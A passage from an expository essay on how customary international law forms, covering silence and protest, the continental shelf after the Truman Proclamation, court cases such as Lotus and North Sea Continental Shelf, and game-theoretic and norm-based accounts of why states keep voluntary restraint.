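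Thailand would have lost even if it had privately thought the map was wrong, because France was entitled to rely on Thailand's conduct. Private belief does matter for *opinio juris*, which concerns what states accept as law. If a government says nothing about a practice it privately considers illegal, its silence is misleading evidence.

Several governments made this point in their comments to the International Law Commission. Israel observed that a state may let foreign boats fish in its waters for diplomatic reasons, and argued that only express evidence could show that a state's silence came from a legal conviction. The United States gave the example of a government that believes an injured citizen's claim against another country is sound but declines to take it up to avoid a quarrel. It wanted silence to count only if the state had decided not to react "out of a sense of legal obligation".

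The Commission kept the wording of the paragraph. Israel's test would have left silence with almost no role, since a government that publicly explained its silence would have supplied the evidence itself. The Czech Republic made a more workable suggestion, to distinguish the silence of states directly affected by a practice from the silence of other states. The commentary partly does this by tying the need for a reaction to the silent state's interests. It also accepts that tolerance is evidence only when it amounts to concurrence, and that a state may have other reasons for not acting.

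New Zealand and the Netherlands also pointed out that a government may have protested in confidence. This should matter little between the two states involved, because the claimant has received the protest. It matters a good deal for customary law, because a lawyer who searches the public record will not find the protest and may count the protesting state among those that concurred.

### Four hundred reports of self-defence

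Arguments from silence are common in the law on when states may use force. Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defence but requires states that use it to report immediately to the Security Council. In *Quantum of Silence*, Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum (2019) catalogued these reports from October 1945 to the end of 2018. They defined silence as the lack of any publicly discernible response to a legal position, whether a state expressed that position in words or through conduct.

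*Silence and the Use of Force in International Law* (2019) identifies more than 400 reports and finds that other UN members are apparently not routinely told of them. Some governments may therefore have failed to object to a claim of self-defence because they did not know anyone had made it. Under Conclusion 10(3), their silence would not count as evidence of acceptance unless the use of force was so well known that they must have heard about it and its legal justification some other way.

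Lewis and colleagues concluded that no amount of silence has clear legal force by itself. They thought that only "qualified silence", which meets further conditions, might have legal force, and that lawyers should not lightly presume it. They also examined how scholars use silence in writing about military operations, from Israel's 1976 raid on Entebbe airport in Uganda to the campaign against Islamic State in Syria that began in 2014. Scholars who gave silence legal weight did so more often than not to support wider claims to use force. This is unsurprising, because the state that used force is usually the one that needs other states' silence to count as acceptance.

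The figure of 400 counts all the claims to which other states might have responded, not just those that went unanswered. The finding about scholars concerns how academics argue, which may not be how courts decide. Still, the failure to notify states is a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer a new rule from their silence. The problem has become more pressing because states have increasingly reported acting in self-defence against armed groups on the territory of countries that had not consented, according to Harvard Law School's *Modirzadeh briefs UN on self-defense and state silence*.

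In *‘Targeted killing’ and the lack of acquiescence*, Schweiger (2019) rejected the common view that governments' silence about targeted killings, including American drone strikes, was acquiescence in a broader right of self-defence.

### Protest

A government that does not want its silence to count as acceptance can send a note. The note should identify the claim and state plainly that the government does not accept it. In the Vestrian example, Calder could have protected itself with a short letter when the patrols first turned its tankers back. If Vestria kept enforcing the rule, Calder would have been wise to write again, because one old letter followed by years of compliance might suggest that it had changed its mind.

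Governments also use general disclaimers. In its 2018 comments to the Commission, the United States warned that its failure to comment on any part of the commentaries did not mean that it agreed. Such a disclaimer takes little effort, but it is probably weaker than a specific protest, because if one sentence could reserve a state's position on everything, no state would ever acquiesce.

Since 1979 the United States' freedom-of-navigation programme has challenged maritime claims that the US considers broader than the law allows, whether made by allies or rivals. The programme combines diplomatic protests with sending warships and military aircraft through the claimed areas. Sailing through without asking permission contradicts a claim that permission is necessary, and creates practice that lawyers can cite later.

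Few other countries have the navy for this, but they do not need one to preserve their legal position. The International Law Commission says that states can object to an emerging custom with a clear verbal objection, without physical action. The voyages are more useful for keeping a disputed claim from becoming normal in practice, which might happen if all foreign ships complied with it while their governments protested.

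### The persistent objector

Protest can also make a state a persistent objector, meaning that the customary rule it objects to does not bind it. The state must object before the rule exists, express its objection clearly, make it known to other states, and keep objecting. Complaints inside its own government therefore do not count. A state that waits until the rule exists cannot exempt itself by objecting, because, as the Commission puts it, there is "no such thing as a subsequent objector rule".

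In the *Fisheries* case, for example, Britain relied on a supposed rule that a closing line across a bay could be no longer than ten miles. The Court did not accept that the rule was general law, and said that in any event it would not apply to Norway, because Norway had always opposed attempts to apply it to the Norwegian coast. Britain had weakened its own case by staying silent during the decades when Norway was objecting.

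If many states object, none of them needs the exemption, because the practice is not general enough to become custom. The status matters only to a state that rejects a rule most others accept, and this is a large part of why it is hard to keep. Other states increasingly act as if the rule is settled. The objector has to restate its position whenever silence would suggest that it has given up, and its ministries, courts and diplomats have to avoid significantly contradicting that position for decades. The Commission does not expect a reply on every occasion, particularly when a state's position is well known, but the objecting state has to show that it is entitled to the exemption.

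An objecting state may also drop its objection in exchange for something it wants more. When most coastal states were moving towards a territorial sea of up to 12 nautical miles, some governments held out for three, four or six. They eventually dropped their objections as part of an overall settlement on the law of the sea. Once a state abandons its objection, expressly or otherwise, the rule binds it.

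### Mining the deep seabed

A current dispute involves both protest and persistent objection. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the minerals of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction are the common heritage of mankind, and the International Seabed Authority controls mining there. The United States never joined the convention. On 24 April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for American companies to mine the international seabed under a 1980 US statute. The Metals Company, a Canadian mining firm, applied within days through its American subsidiary.

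Objections came quickly. China's foreign ministry said the order violated international law. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, said that no state may exploit these minerals outside the convention's system, and that this rule binds even states that never ratified the convention. The US government has continued regardless, and in January 2026 its ocean agency adopted a rule that lets a company apply for an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit together.

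A government that protests by calling the American plan regrettable or premature at least avoids appearing to approve of it, but one that calls the plan illegal even for a country outside the convention also provides evidence of custom. Complying with a treaty is not in itself evidence of custom, but the International Law Commission notes that when parties apply a treaty's provisions in their relations with non-parties, this may be evidence of *opinio juris*. An official of the Seabed Authority cannot supply that evidence for states, so the governments' own statements matter more.

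If those statements, together with earlier practice, do establish a customary ban on mining outside the Authority's system, the United States could answer that it is a persistent objector. It has long maintained that deep-sea mining is one of the freedoms of the high seas, and the 1980 statute rests on that view. But its record is less consistent than Norway's. In 1970 it voted for the General Assembly resolution that declared the seabed's resources the common heritage of mankind, and in 1994 it signed, but never ratified, an agreement revising the convention's mining rules. American lawyers can say that the 1970 principle was to be defined by a treaty the country would accept, and that it never accepted one. That argument is respectable, but the United States needs it only because it voted for the resolution and signed the agreement.

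## How a claim that others copy becomes customary law

The American plans for seabed mining concern the ocean floor beyond every country's continental shelf. In law, a state's continental shelf is the area of seabed off its coast where it alone may drill for oil or dig for minerals. Every coastal state now has this right, which goes back to an announcement the United States made in 1945 without seeking anyone's agreement. Other governments turned the American claim into general law in little more than a decade, mostly by claiming the same right for themselves.

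### What Truman claimed and what he left open

Before 1945, most of the law of the sea was custom, which recognised two zones. Scharf (2013), in *The Truman Proclamation on the Continental Shelf*, explains that each coastal state was sovereign over a narrow belt of water along its shore, and that the high seas farther out were unregulated. Neither set of rules gave a government a clear right to claim the oil beneath the seabed thirty miles offshore or to stop a foreign company from drilling there.

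On 28 September 1945, President Truman claimed that right for the United States in *US Presidential Proclamation No. 2667* (Truman, 1945). He said that the resources of the shelf off the American coast were subject to American "jurisdiction and control", and that using them was already practicable or soon would be. He argued that nobody could work the deposits without cooperation from the shore, that the shelf was an extension of the land, and that oil pools often ran out under the sea from the land. He also argued that a coastal nation had to watch such activities for its own protection. These reasons were not specific to the United States, and Truman wrote that jurisdiction by "the contiguous nation" was reasonable and just, so any government with a coast could use his argument.

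Truman claimed the resources of the continental shelf but not the water above it, which would remain high seas, open to navigation. This gave the maritime powers less reason to object.

The Proclamation did not define the shelf's outer limit. *The Outer Limits of the Continental Shelf Under Customary International Law* (Baumert 2018) notes that a White House press release mentioned a depth of generally no more than 100 fathoms, or 600 feet. Where two countries shared a shelf, Truman said only that they would settle the boundary "in accordance with equitable principles".

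### The governments that followed

Mexico made a similar claim a month later. The American Branch of the International Law Association's *Subsoil of the Sea*, a committee report of 1950, lists the claims that lawyers then knew of. These are the main ones that came after Truman's:

| Date | State | Form of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 1945 | Mexico | Presidential proclamation |
| 11 October 1946 | Argentina | Decree |
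| June 1947 | Chile | Presidential declaration |
| 1 August 1947 | Peru | Supreme decree |
| 22 January 1948 | Nicaragua | Article of the constitution |
| 27 July 1948 | Costa Rica | Decree |
| 26 November 1948 | Britain, for the Bahamas and Jamaica | Orders in Council |
| 19 May 1949 | Iran | Government bill |
| 28 May 1949 | Saudi Arabia | Royal decree |
| 8 June 1949 | Qatar | Ruler's proclamation |

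Other governments had made similar claims before Truman. Britain and Venezuela divided the seabed of the Gulf of Paria by treaty in 1942, and Argentina issued a decree in January 1944. But later governments treated the American announcement as the precedent. Chile's declaration, for example, cited those of the United States, Mexico and Argentina.

Some governments went further than Truman had. Mexico incorporated its shelf into its national territory. Chile and Peru also claimed the sea itself out to 200 nautical miles. The United States and Britain protested against the claims to the sea but not against the claims to the shelf. Their silence about the shelf is better evidence of acceptance than silence usually is, because they had plainly read the declarations and objected to the parts they disliked.

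The American Branch's committee reported a "total absence of objection" to the Proclamation and concluded that the coastal state's right was already established law. Some members of the Association thought this premature and wanted a treaty. The committee acknowledged in reply that its conclusion was a prediction about what states would do, and that the result suited American interests, so it was not a neutral observer. Its list somewhat overstates the number of governments that had decided for themselves, since the Bahamas and Jamaica were British colonies, and Qatar, Kuwait and the Trucial Coast were under British protection.

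The prediction was right, though. Hersch Lauterpacht, a leading international lawyer of the time, wrote in 1950 that a major change in international law had seldom come about peacefully "more rapidly and amidst more general acquiescence and approval". In 1951 the International Law Commission included the coastal state's right in its draft articles on the law of the sea. In 1958 a conference in Geneva adopted the Convention on the Continental Shelf, and Article 2 gave the coastal state "sovereign rights" to explore the shelf and exploit its natural resources. Under the same article these rights do not depend on occupation or on any express proclamation, so even states that had never copied Truman's claim had them.

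### Why the rule bound everyone else

The Truman Proclamation could not have done this alone, because a declaration binds other states only if they clearly accept it. The International Law Commission states this rule in its Guiding Principle 9 and discusses the proclamation there because it looks like a counterexample. The United States wanted to impose duties on other countries, or at least to limit their rights on the American shelf, and every country now has a duty to leave that shelf alone.

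According to the Commission, other states responded to the Proclamation with similar claims of their own rather than, strictly speaking, accepting it. Those claims began a customary process that led "in a very short time" to a new rule, and the duty to stay off the American shelf comes from that rule.

A copied claim is unusually good evidence of custom because it supplies both of custom's elements. Peru's decree was state practice, and it also took the position that international law allowed a coastal state to make such a claim, which is *opinio juris*. A government that claims a shelf because it has a coast cannot easily deny one to its neighbour. Once enough governments had taken this position, the rule also covered states that had said nothing, including landlocked ones with no shelf to claim.

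### A rule that did not spread

The International Court of Justice (1969) examined this history in the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases, in which West Germany disputed its seabed boundaries with Denmark and the Netherlands. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to use equidistance, which gives each patch of seabed to the state with the nearest coast. The German coast curves inward between theirs, so the two equidistance lines would have converged in front of it and left Germany with a small share.

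Article 6 of the 1958 Convention provided for equidistance if the neighbours could not agree and no special circumstances justified another line. West Germany had signed the Convention but never ratified it. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that it had accepted Article 6 anyway through its public statements and conduct. The Court answered that only a "very definite, very consistent course of conduct" could show such acceptance, and asked why a government that wanted to be bound had not simply ratified. Germany might have recognized in its declarations that coastal states have rights over the shelf, but that did not amount to accepting a particular method of drawing boundaries. The Court also found no evidence that the two neighbours had relied on Germany's conduct to their detriment, as estoppel would require.

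They also argued that equidistance had become custom, which would bind Germany whether it had accepted the rule or not. A state joining the Convention could make reservations to any article except the first three, which defined the shelf and the coastal state's rights. The Court inferred that the drafters regarded those three as existing or emerging custom, but not Article 6, which contained the equidistance rule. The International Law Commission had proposed equidistance with considerable hesitation, partly as an experiment.

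The Court said a treaty rule can still become custom later. Very widespread and representative participation in the treaty might be enough, even if little time has passed, provided it includes the states whose interests are "specially affected". Baumert takes these to be the coastal states. A short period of practice after the treaty does not necessarily prevent the rule from becoming custom either. But state practice in that period, including that of the specially affected states, must have been "extensive and virtually uniform", and must show a general recognition that a legal rule or obligation is involved.

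Equidistance failed these tests. The Convention had been in force for less than five years, and the number of states that had joined it was respectable but hardly sufficient. Denmark and the Netherlands cited about fifteen boundaries based on equidistance, but more than half the states concerned had joined the Convention or soon would, so they were presumably just applying it. The Court found "not a shred of evidence" that the others thought custom required the method. Almost all the examples also involved coasts facing each other across the sea, where a line down the middle is much less likely to be unfair. The Court ruled against Denmark and the Netherlands by 11 votes to 6, according to Refworld's *Analysis of North Sea Continental Shelf Cases*.

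The judges contrasted this with the Truman Proclamation, which they called the starting point of the law on the subject. Its main doctrine, that a coastal state has a right to the continental shelf off its shores, had prevailed over all others. Even its short sentence on boundaries had influenced later law more than Article 6 had, because the ideas of agreement and equitable principles had "underlain all the subsequent history". However, the Court never applied its tests for rapid custom to the coastal state's right, which nobody in the case disputed. It set out those tests while explaining why the rule in Article 6 had failed them.

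### Can custom be instant?

Lawyers used to expect custom to take a generation or more to form. French doctrine generally required at least forty years and German doctrine thirty, according to Scharf (2014) in *Accelerated Formation of Customary International Law*. The right to the continental shelf went from Truman's announcement to the Geneva treaty in thirteen years, and Scharf reports that Lauterpacht regarded it as virtually "instant custom" after only five.

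Bin Cheng gave the phrase a more radical meaning in 1965, in an article about UN General Assembly resolutions on outer space. Cheng argued that custom has only one element, *opinio juris*, and that practice is one way of proving it. On this view, custom can form as soon as governments openly agree on what the law is, even before they act on it. A General Assembly resolution can be evidence of that agreement. Cheng applied this theory cautiously and concluded that the space resolutions did not bind the UN's members.

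Cheng's argument is attractive for new activities, where there may be little practice. But a vote in the General Assembly commits a government to very little, and many governments vote for a resolution because they know it isn't binding. Until they have had to follow the rule when it was inconvenient, it is hard to tell whether they believed it was law or were only being polite. The 1969 judgment also undercuts Cheng's argument, since it requires both a settled practice and a belief that the law demands it. It supports him only on the point that custom can form quickly.

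The continental shelf is a poor example of Cheng's theory. The custom formed quickly, but there was plenty of practice to support it, since by 1958 governments had issued decrees, passed laws and drawn boundaries.

Scharf explains the speed differently. He thinks a period of fundamental change, such as the technological and economic change after the Second World War, can let custom form faster and with less practice than usual. This fits the case of the continental shelf, but change alone does not seem to be enough. Private launches and large satellite constellations have transformed spaceflight, yet Sandler (2025) finds in *Governing Outer Space* that attempts to create custom there have not produced a coherent set of norms that states widely accept as binding.

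### Satellites and silence

Space law acquired one customary rule very quickly in its early years, more through other states' silence than through imitation. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which passed over many countries without their permission. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, every state has complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory. No treaty fixed the height at which airspace ended, so a government could have argued that Sputnik was trespassing, but none formally protested.

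The United States launched its own satellite in January 1958, and France became the third country to launch one on its own rocket only in 1965. For more than seven years, only two states could copy each other's launches. Free passage became a general rule because the states underneath did not object. They knew about the satellites, which were front-page news, and the flights crossed their territory, so their silence meets the usual conditions for acquiescence fairly well. In 1961 the General Assembly declared outer space free for all states to explore and use, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made this a treaty rule.

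Most governments probably stayed silent partly because they had no means of stopping a satellite, though they could still have sent a protest note. The United States had a further motive for silence. It was planning reconnaissance satellites, and would have damaged its own case by claiming that Sputnik needed permission.

### The shelf in 2023

Governments are still working out how far the continental shelf extends. The 1958 Convention defined it as the seabed down to a depth of 200 metres, or deeper if anyone could exploit the resources there, so the limit moved outward as drilling improved. Article 76 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea replaced this with a limit of 200 nautical miles, or further if the seabed's geology meets certain technical tests.

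On 19 December 2023 the US State Department published the outer limits of the country's continental shelf beyond 200 nautical miles. *The Continental Shelf Beyond 200 Nautical Miles* (Baumert 2024) describes an area of about a million square kilometres, roughly twice the size of California, in seven regions, with more than half of it in the Arctic. Seventy-five other countries had already asserted such limits. All of them are parties to the 1982 convention and had sent their data for review to the scientific commission that the convention set up. The United States said that the technical rules in the convention's Article 76 were customary law and that it had followed them. It also said it was open to filing with the commission even though it was not a party.

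Russia rejected the limits in March 2024, complaining that the United States had acted unilaterally and outside the established procedure. The argument behind this complaint dates to 1982, when Tommy Koh, president of the conference that negotiated the convention, said that non-parties could not invoke Article 76. He regarded the wider shelf as part of a bargain in which coastal states also agreed to share revenue from mining beyond 200 miles.

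Baumert, a State Department lawyer writing in his own name, thinks later practice has made that objection obsolete. He cites practice that the treaty did not require. India and Pakistan defined their shelves by the outer edge of the continental margin in 1976, before the convention existed. Syria and Venezuela, which never joined it, have used similar definitions. In 2023 the International Court of Justice reaffirmed that the first paragraph of Article 76 is customary law, but it did not rule on the detailed formulas in the next six paragraphs.

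Baumert's argument about the technical rules is stronger. Russia's objection does little to weaken their status as custom, since Russia uses the same rules for its own Arctic shelf and was mainly complaining about procedure. The duty to submit limits to the commission is harder to describe as custom, because it depends on an institution that the treaty created. A country that skips the review may be entitled to its shelf but have more trouble persuading others that it measured the shelf correctly.

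Baumert also objects to newspapers calling the announcement a "claim". He argues that a state has its shelf automatically and that the United States was only publishing the coordinates. He is right about the law, but by publishing the coordinates the United States also warned other countries not to treat those areas as part of the international seabed.

### What a government gained by copying

Truman's claim probably spread so fast because each government that copied it gained exclusive rights to whatever lay under its own shelf. In return it had to give up drilling off other countries' coasts, which few governments in the 1940s could do anyway. Landlocked states gained nothing, but they also had no offshore industry to protect. Even the extra claims by Chile and Peru fit this explanation. Their shelves are narrow, so Truman's formula offered them little, and they also claimed the fishing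 grounds over the shelf and farther out to sea.

Equidistance had no such advantage, because a boundary that gives one neighbour more seabed gives the other less, and West Germany had good reason to resist it. Similarly, in 1976 several equatorial countries claimed the parts of the geostationary orbit above their territory, where a satellite stays over one point on the equator. Countries away from the equator could not make the same claim and would have lost free use of the orbit by accepting it, and the claim never became law. Promises of restraint also spread less easily than Truman's claim, because a government that copies one gives up an option and gains no oil or other resource in return.

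## Why states copy restraint, and why restraint seldom becomes law

Even if many states give up the same option, lawyers struggle to show that this has created a legal rule, because states often hold back for reasons unrelated to law.

### Abstention without a duty

On 2 August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided on the high seas with a Turkish ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Istanbul, Turkey prosecuted Lieutenant Demons, the ship's officer of the watch. France claimed that only the state whose flag a ship flies may try its officers over a collision. As one of its arguments, France pointed out that collisions often led to civil suits but rarely to criminal trials, and inferred that states had tacitly agreed to leave prosecutions to the flag state.

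The Permanent Court rejected the inference in 1927 because a habit of abstaining does not prove a sense of duty. According to the judgment on WorldCourts, the judges then looked at cases in which states had departed from the supposed rule. Italian and Belgian courts had exercised criminal jurisdiction over collisions that concerned France and Germany, and neither the French nor the German government had protested. The Court thought they would hardly have stayed silent if they had believed the trials were illegal.

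The judges split evenly, and the President's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. One dissenter, Judge Loder, warned against reading much into a lack of diplomatic disputes, since states quarrel over a foreign law only when somebody applies it. His warning is fair for laws that nobody has used, but the Italian and Belgian courts had applied theirs.

The International Law Commission adds that nobody may simply assume a state abstained deliberately. Other states must also know about the abstention, so a government that quietly cancels a weapons programme contributes nothing to customary law until they find out.

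### Fifty years without a nuclear attack

Nuclear weapons were a harder case, because nuclear-armed states had certainly considered using them. No state had done so in war since August 1945. The UN General Assembly asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of these weapons, and the International Court of Justice (1996) replied with an advisory opinion, which does not bind states.

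Governments that considered nuclear weapons illegal argued that half a century of consistent non-use showed that even the states possessing them believed they were legally bound not to use them. Other governments replied that they had always reserved the right to use the weapons in self-defence, and that the circumstances that might justify doing so had fortunately never arisen. The Court found states "profoundly divided" about what non-use meant, so it could not find the necessary *opinio juris*.

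Weapons would go unused under either a legal ban or successful deterrence, so the record of non-use alone could not show which was responsible. Governments' statements about their weapons could show this, and several governments had said for decades that they were prepared to use them.

Even the nuclear powers' promises of restraint were weak evidence of a ban. Under a protocol to the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone, the five recognised nuclear powers promised not to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's members. Britain and the United States said they might reconsider if a member committed aggression with a nuclear power's support, and France preserved its right of self-defence. The members did not object, and the Court mentioned their silence when it explained why such promises did not amount to a general treaty ban. A promise with exceptions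 can therefore support the view that the conduct is lawful where the promise does not apply.

Since 1961 the General Assembly had also repeatedly passed resolutions declaring the use of nuclear weapons illegal. The Court accepted that a series of resolutions may show *opinio juris* gradually developing, but several of these had drawn many negative votes and abstentions. It also noted that the first resolution had derived the illegality of using nuclear weapons from the general rules of war. If a specific ban had existed, the Assembly could simply have cited it. The Court saw a "nascent *opinio juris*", held back by the continuing practice of deterrence.

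The Court still found that nuclear attacks would generally violate the law of armed conflict, though it could not decide whether this held for a state whose survival was at stake. It based that finding on the rules that govern all weapons, not on the fifty years of restraint.

States that wanted a specific ban on nuclear weapons eventually wrote one, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons* (2026) traces the treaty partly to the Court's finding that no comprehensive ban existed. States adopted it in 2017 and it entered into force in January 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

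### The word "voluntary"

Governments often state in the text of a promise that it is voluntary or not legally binding. Such wording leaves the promise little chance of helping to create customary law. The International Law Commission says that a practice states feel free to follow or disregard does not contribute to a customary rule. It adds that if a state acts in line with a supposed rule while saying that no such rule exists, the statement may cancel the effect of the conduct.

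In the Vestrian example, a lawyer arguing that no custom against tank washing existed would only need to produce a declaration in which the governments called their restraint voluntary.

The Commission has begun work on written agreements of this kind. Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*, reported that the Commission's drafting committee had defined them as agreements that "as such" create no rights or obligations under international law. It chose "as such" because these agreements may still have some legal relevance. Some members pointed out, for example, that a non-binding agreement can help show how states interpret an existing treaty. The Commission will return to such effects at later sessions. One member, Oyarzabal (2024), expressed reservations about considering the potential legal effect of non-binding agreements on the interpretation of other rules.

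Defenders of these labels usually argue that many governments would promise nothing without them. A minister can sign a political declaration without asking parliament to ratify a treaty. In remarks published by the Council of Europe, the Commission's special rapporteur said that his proposals do not reduce the flexibility that international negotiations require.

Governments can reasonably label a first promise voluntary, because the label records only what they accepted when they signed. They can later come to regard the same conduct as a legal duty and say so. The label is harder to defend if they repeat it at every anniversary, since each repetition is new evidence that they still feel free to stop.

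### Restraint as a repeated game

Restraint can still last for years without law. Game theorists explain this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each side does better by breaking the restraint whatever the other does, but both do worse if both break it than if both keep it. When the game is repeated, each side has a reason to hold back, because the other may respond to a breach by breaking the restraint in later rounds.

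Suppose two states have stopped testing a weapon, and each gains R points a year while both refrain. A state that tests in secret gets T that year, which is more than R. The other state has a probability q of detecting a breach in any given year. If it does, it starts testing too, and from the following year both get only P, which is less than R. Governments care less about the future than the present, so they value a point next year at d points today, where d is between 0 and 1.

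A secret test gains T − R at once. If the other state detects it, the tester loses R − P in every later year. The discounted value of that loss is (R − P) × d/(1 − d), because d + d² + d³ and so on adds up to d/(1 − d). Detection happens only with chance q, so the expected loss is q times this amount. Restraint holds if the gain is no larger than the expected loss. Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives:

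(T − R)(1 − d) ≤ d · q · (R − P)

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, a breach gains 2 points now and risks a loss worth 18. Restraint holds if the chance of detection is at least 2/18, or about 0.11. If a technical advance raises T to 9, the gain rises to 6 points and the chance of detection must be at least 6/18, or about 0.33. The same thresholds apply to a state that plans to cheat every year until somebody notices.

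| T | R | P | d | Lowest q at which restraint holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 |

In the third row, P is almost as high as R. The state would lose little if the other abandoned restraint, so it needs closer watching. In the last row, its leaders value next year's payoff at only half of this year's, perhaps because they expect to lose office, and restraint lasts only if detection is certain.

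The model also suggests why a state might copy another's restraint even though it gains no oil or territory by doing so. If the state expects its own tests to provoke its rival's, it must stop testing to get the rival to refrain. It has no such motive if the rival would refrain anyway or would keep testing regardless.

### What the model leaves out

The threat to abandon restraint forever after a breach, which game theorists call a grim trigger, is not very believable. Norman and Trachtman point out in *The Customary International Law Game* that both sides would gain by making peace. A state that expects forgiveness has less reason to show restraint. But they argue that the victim might refuse even the first reconciliation if it expected breach and reconciliation to keep recurring.

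They also consider a milder punishment called penance, in which the offender must follow the rule for a while as the victim breaks it, and then cooperation resumes. They see a form of this in the international law on countermeasures, which a wronged state may use only to make the offender stop and make amends, and only in proportion to the injury.

Penance is more believable but deters less. If it lasts one year, in which the offender gets 0 points instead of 3, the possible loss is worth only 2.7 points, compared with 18 under the grim trigger. With T = 5, the chance of detection must be at least 0.74 to deter a violation, and with T = 9 even certain detection would not deter one.

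The two-state model also omits group size. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups seldom act in their common interest without coercion or some other special incentive, because each member gains less from cooperating and cheats are harder to monitor and punish. Norman and Trachtman reply that these are conjectures that may not always hold. Technology can make monitoring easier, and the number of states that matter may be small. They cite the lawyer Oscar Schachter, who thought that three or four states with navies had made most of the law of the sea.

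A larger group can strengthen or weaken a state's reason to cooperate. A shared technical standard becomes more useful as more states adopt it, which gives later states a stronger reason to join. In a cartel, the more members comply, the more another member gains by cheating. Giving up a weapon could easily resemble a cartel, because the last state to keep it would have an advantage over all the others. Norman and Trachtman also think that cooperation depends on the least patient state, and that the others may sometimes do better to leave it out.

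Other omissions matter more for dangerous technologies. The model assumes there is always another round, but a breach might give one state too great an advantage for its rivals to punish it. The model also leaves out false alarms. If intelligence agencies sometimes report tests that never happened, harsh punishment can end restraint that both sides were keeping. And it treats each state as one person with fixed preferences, although its navy and foreign ministry may want different things.

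Restraint can be stable in the model even though no actor believes that the law requires it (*opinio juris*). This is one reason scholars disagree about how much law influences states' behavior.

### Three explanations of why states comply

Goldsmith and Posner (1999) argue in *A Theory of Customary International Law* that customary law has very little effect on how states behave. They examine neutrality, diplomatic immunity, maritime jurisdiction and prize (the law on capturing ships in wartime). They attribute most of the supposed customary rules to a coincidence of interest, meaning that each state did what it would have done anyway, and the rest to coercion by powerful states or repeated games between two states. On this account, restraint should end soon after the interest or pressure behind it ends, whether or not a government calls it law.

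Norman and Trachtman object that this conclusion is partly true by definition. If scholars assume that states always pursue their interests, and then treat law as separate from interest, law can never explain what they do. But a customary rule may change a state's interests by defining what counts as a breach and tying that breach to the rest of the legal system, which the offender also depends on. The objection shows that Goldsmith and Posner's assumptions cannot rule out that law changed behaviour in the cases they studied, but it does not prove that it did.

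The lawyer Andrew Guzman also assumes that states are self-interested, but gives reputation a much larger role. A state that breaks its word will have more trouble getting others to accept its later promises, and will have to offer more in return. If a detected breach in the game above also lost the state 2 points a year through reduced trust, then with T = 9, restraint would hold at a detection chance of about 0.17 instead of 0.33. Guzman predicts better compliance when promises are clear, breaches are public and the stakes are modest. He predicts much less compliance when a government thinks its security depends on a breach, because the value of a good reputation is limited.

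Reputation is hard to measure, though, and a state may have several. A government that breaks an arms promise may still be trusted by lenders if it keeps paying its debts. A new government may also escape blame for its predecessor's actions. Some leaders even want to look willing to break rules, if that frightens their rivals.

The political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink allow for governments to change their minds about what is right. Their 1998 article, *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, divides a norm's life into three stages. First, norm entrepreneurs, people or organisations convinced that something must change, try to persuade governments. The first states to adopt the norm do so mainly for domestic reasons. Once enough have joined to reach a tipping point, a "norm cascade" begins, in which other states join under international pressure even if few people at home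 are asking for it. In the last stage, internalisation, governments take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

Finnemore and Sikkink thought that a norm seldom reached its tipping point before about a third of all states had adopted it. If they are right, adoption should start slowly and then speed up as late adopters rush in. An internalised norm should also be able to survive a change of interests that would end an ordinary bargain.

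Critics say the theory can be circular. adambrown.info's *Finnemore and Sikkink*, a set of reader's notes, cites the claim that slavery depended on a belief that it was appropriate, when the main evidence for that belief seems to be slavery itself. Burai and Hofmann write more broadly that it is hard to show empirically how much theories of this kind explain. To avoid circular reasoning, a researcher needs evidence of the belief that is independent of the conduct, such as private records in which officials rejected a profitable option because they thought it was wrong.

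A third of all states may also adopt a norm without including the states whose support it most needs. More than seventy states, over a third of the UN's membership, have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of them has any. Finnemore and Sikkink anticipated this problem by distinguishing "critical" states, without which a norm cannot achieve its purpose. The distinction makes their theory more plausible but the one-third figure less useful, because a few critical states may matter more than sixty others.

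The three accounts differ most clearly about a state that suddenly has a strong reason to resume a practice and a good chance of hiding it. Goldsmith and Posner would expect it to resume. Guzman would say the decision depends on how likely exposure is and how much it would harm the state. Finnemore and Sikkink would expect an early adopter to waver, but would say a government that had internalised the norm might never seriously consider resuming. Most public records can't settle the question, because they show what a government did and seldom what it refused to consider.

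### Conditions for hardening

The court rulings and the three theories suggest six conditions that should help voluntary restraint become law. These conditions are hypotheses, and cases in which states renounced weapons or suspended weapons tests can help to check them.

| Condition | Why it should help | What its absence looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Clear content | States can agree on what counts as a breach | Each government defines the practice so as to exclude its own |
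| Low cost of restraint | The temptation, T − R, is small | A technical advance suddenly makes the practice valuable |
| Visible breaches | Detection, q, is likely, and other states can react | States discover violations years later, if at all |
| Participation by those able to do the thing | Their restraint is deliberate and worth having | The members are mostly states that could never have done it |
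| Repeated reaffirmation | Statements over time can show a developing sense of duty | Each new statement calls the practice voluntary |
| Uptake by an institution | Somebody monitors compliance, settles doubtful cases or writes the rule into law | The promise depends on the government that made it |

The first four conditions mostly help restraint last, and could be enough for an informal norm. The last two matter more for law. But reaffirmation needs the right content. The General Assembly condemned nuclear weapons for decades without producing a customary ban, because the states that relied on deterrence kept saying they might use them.

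An institution such as a treaty body, court, regulator or parliament can help even if its members disagree about why they support the rule, since an inspector can check compliance without knowing whether it comes from duty or fear. A legislature can also turn a promise into domestic law without waiting for custom. But the states that matter most may not join an institution, as with the 2017 treaty.

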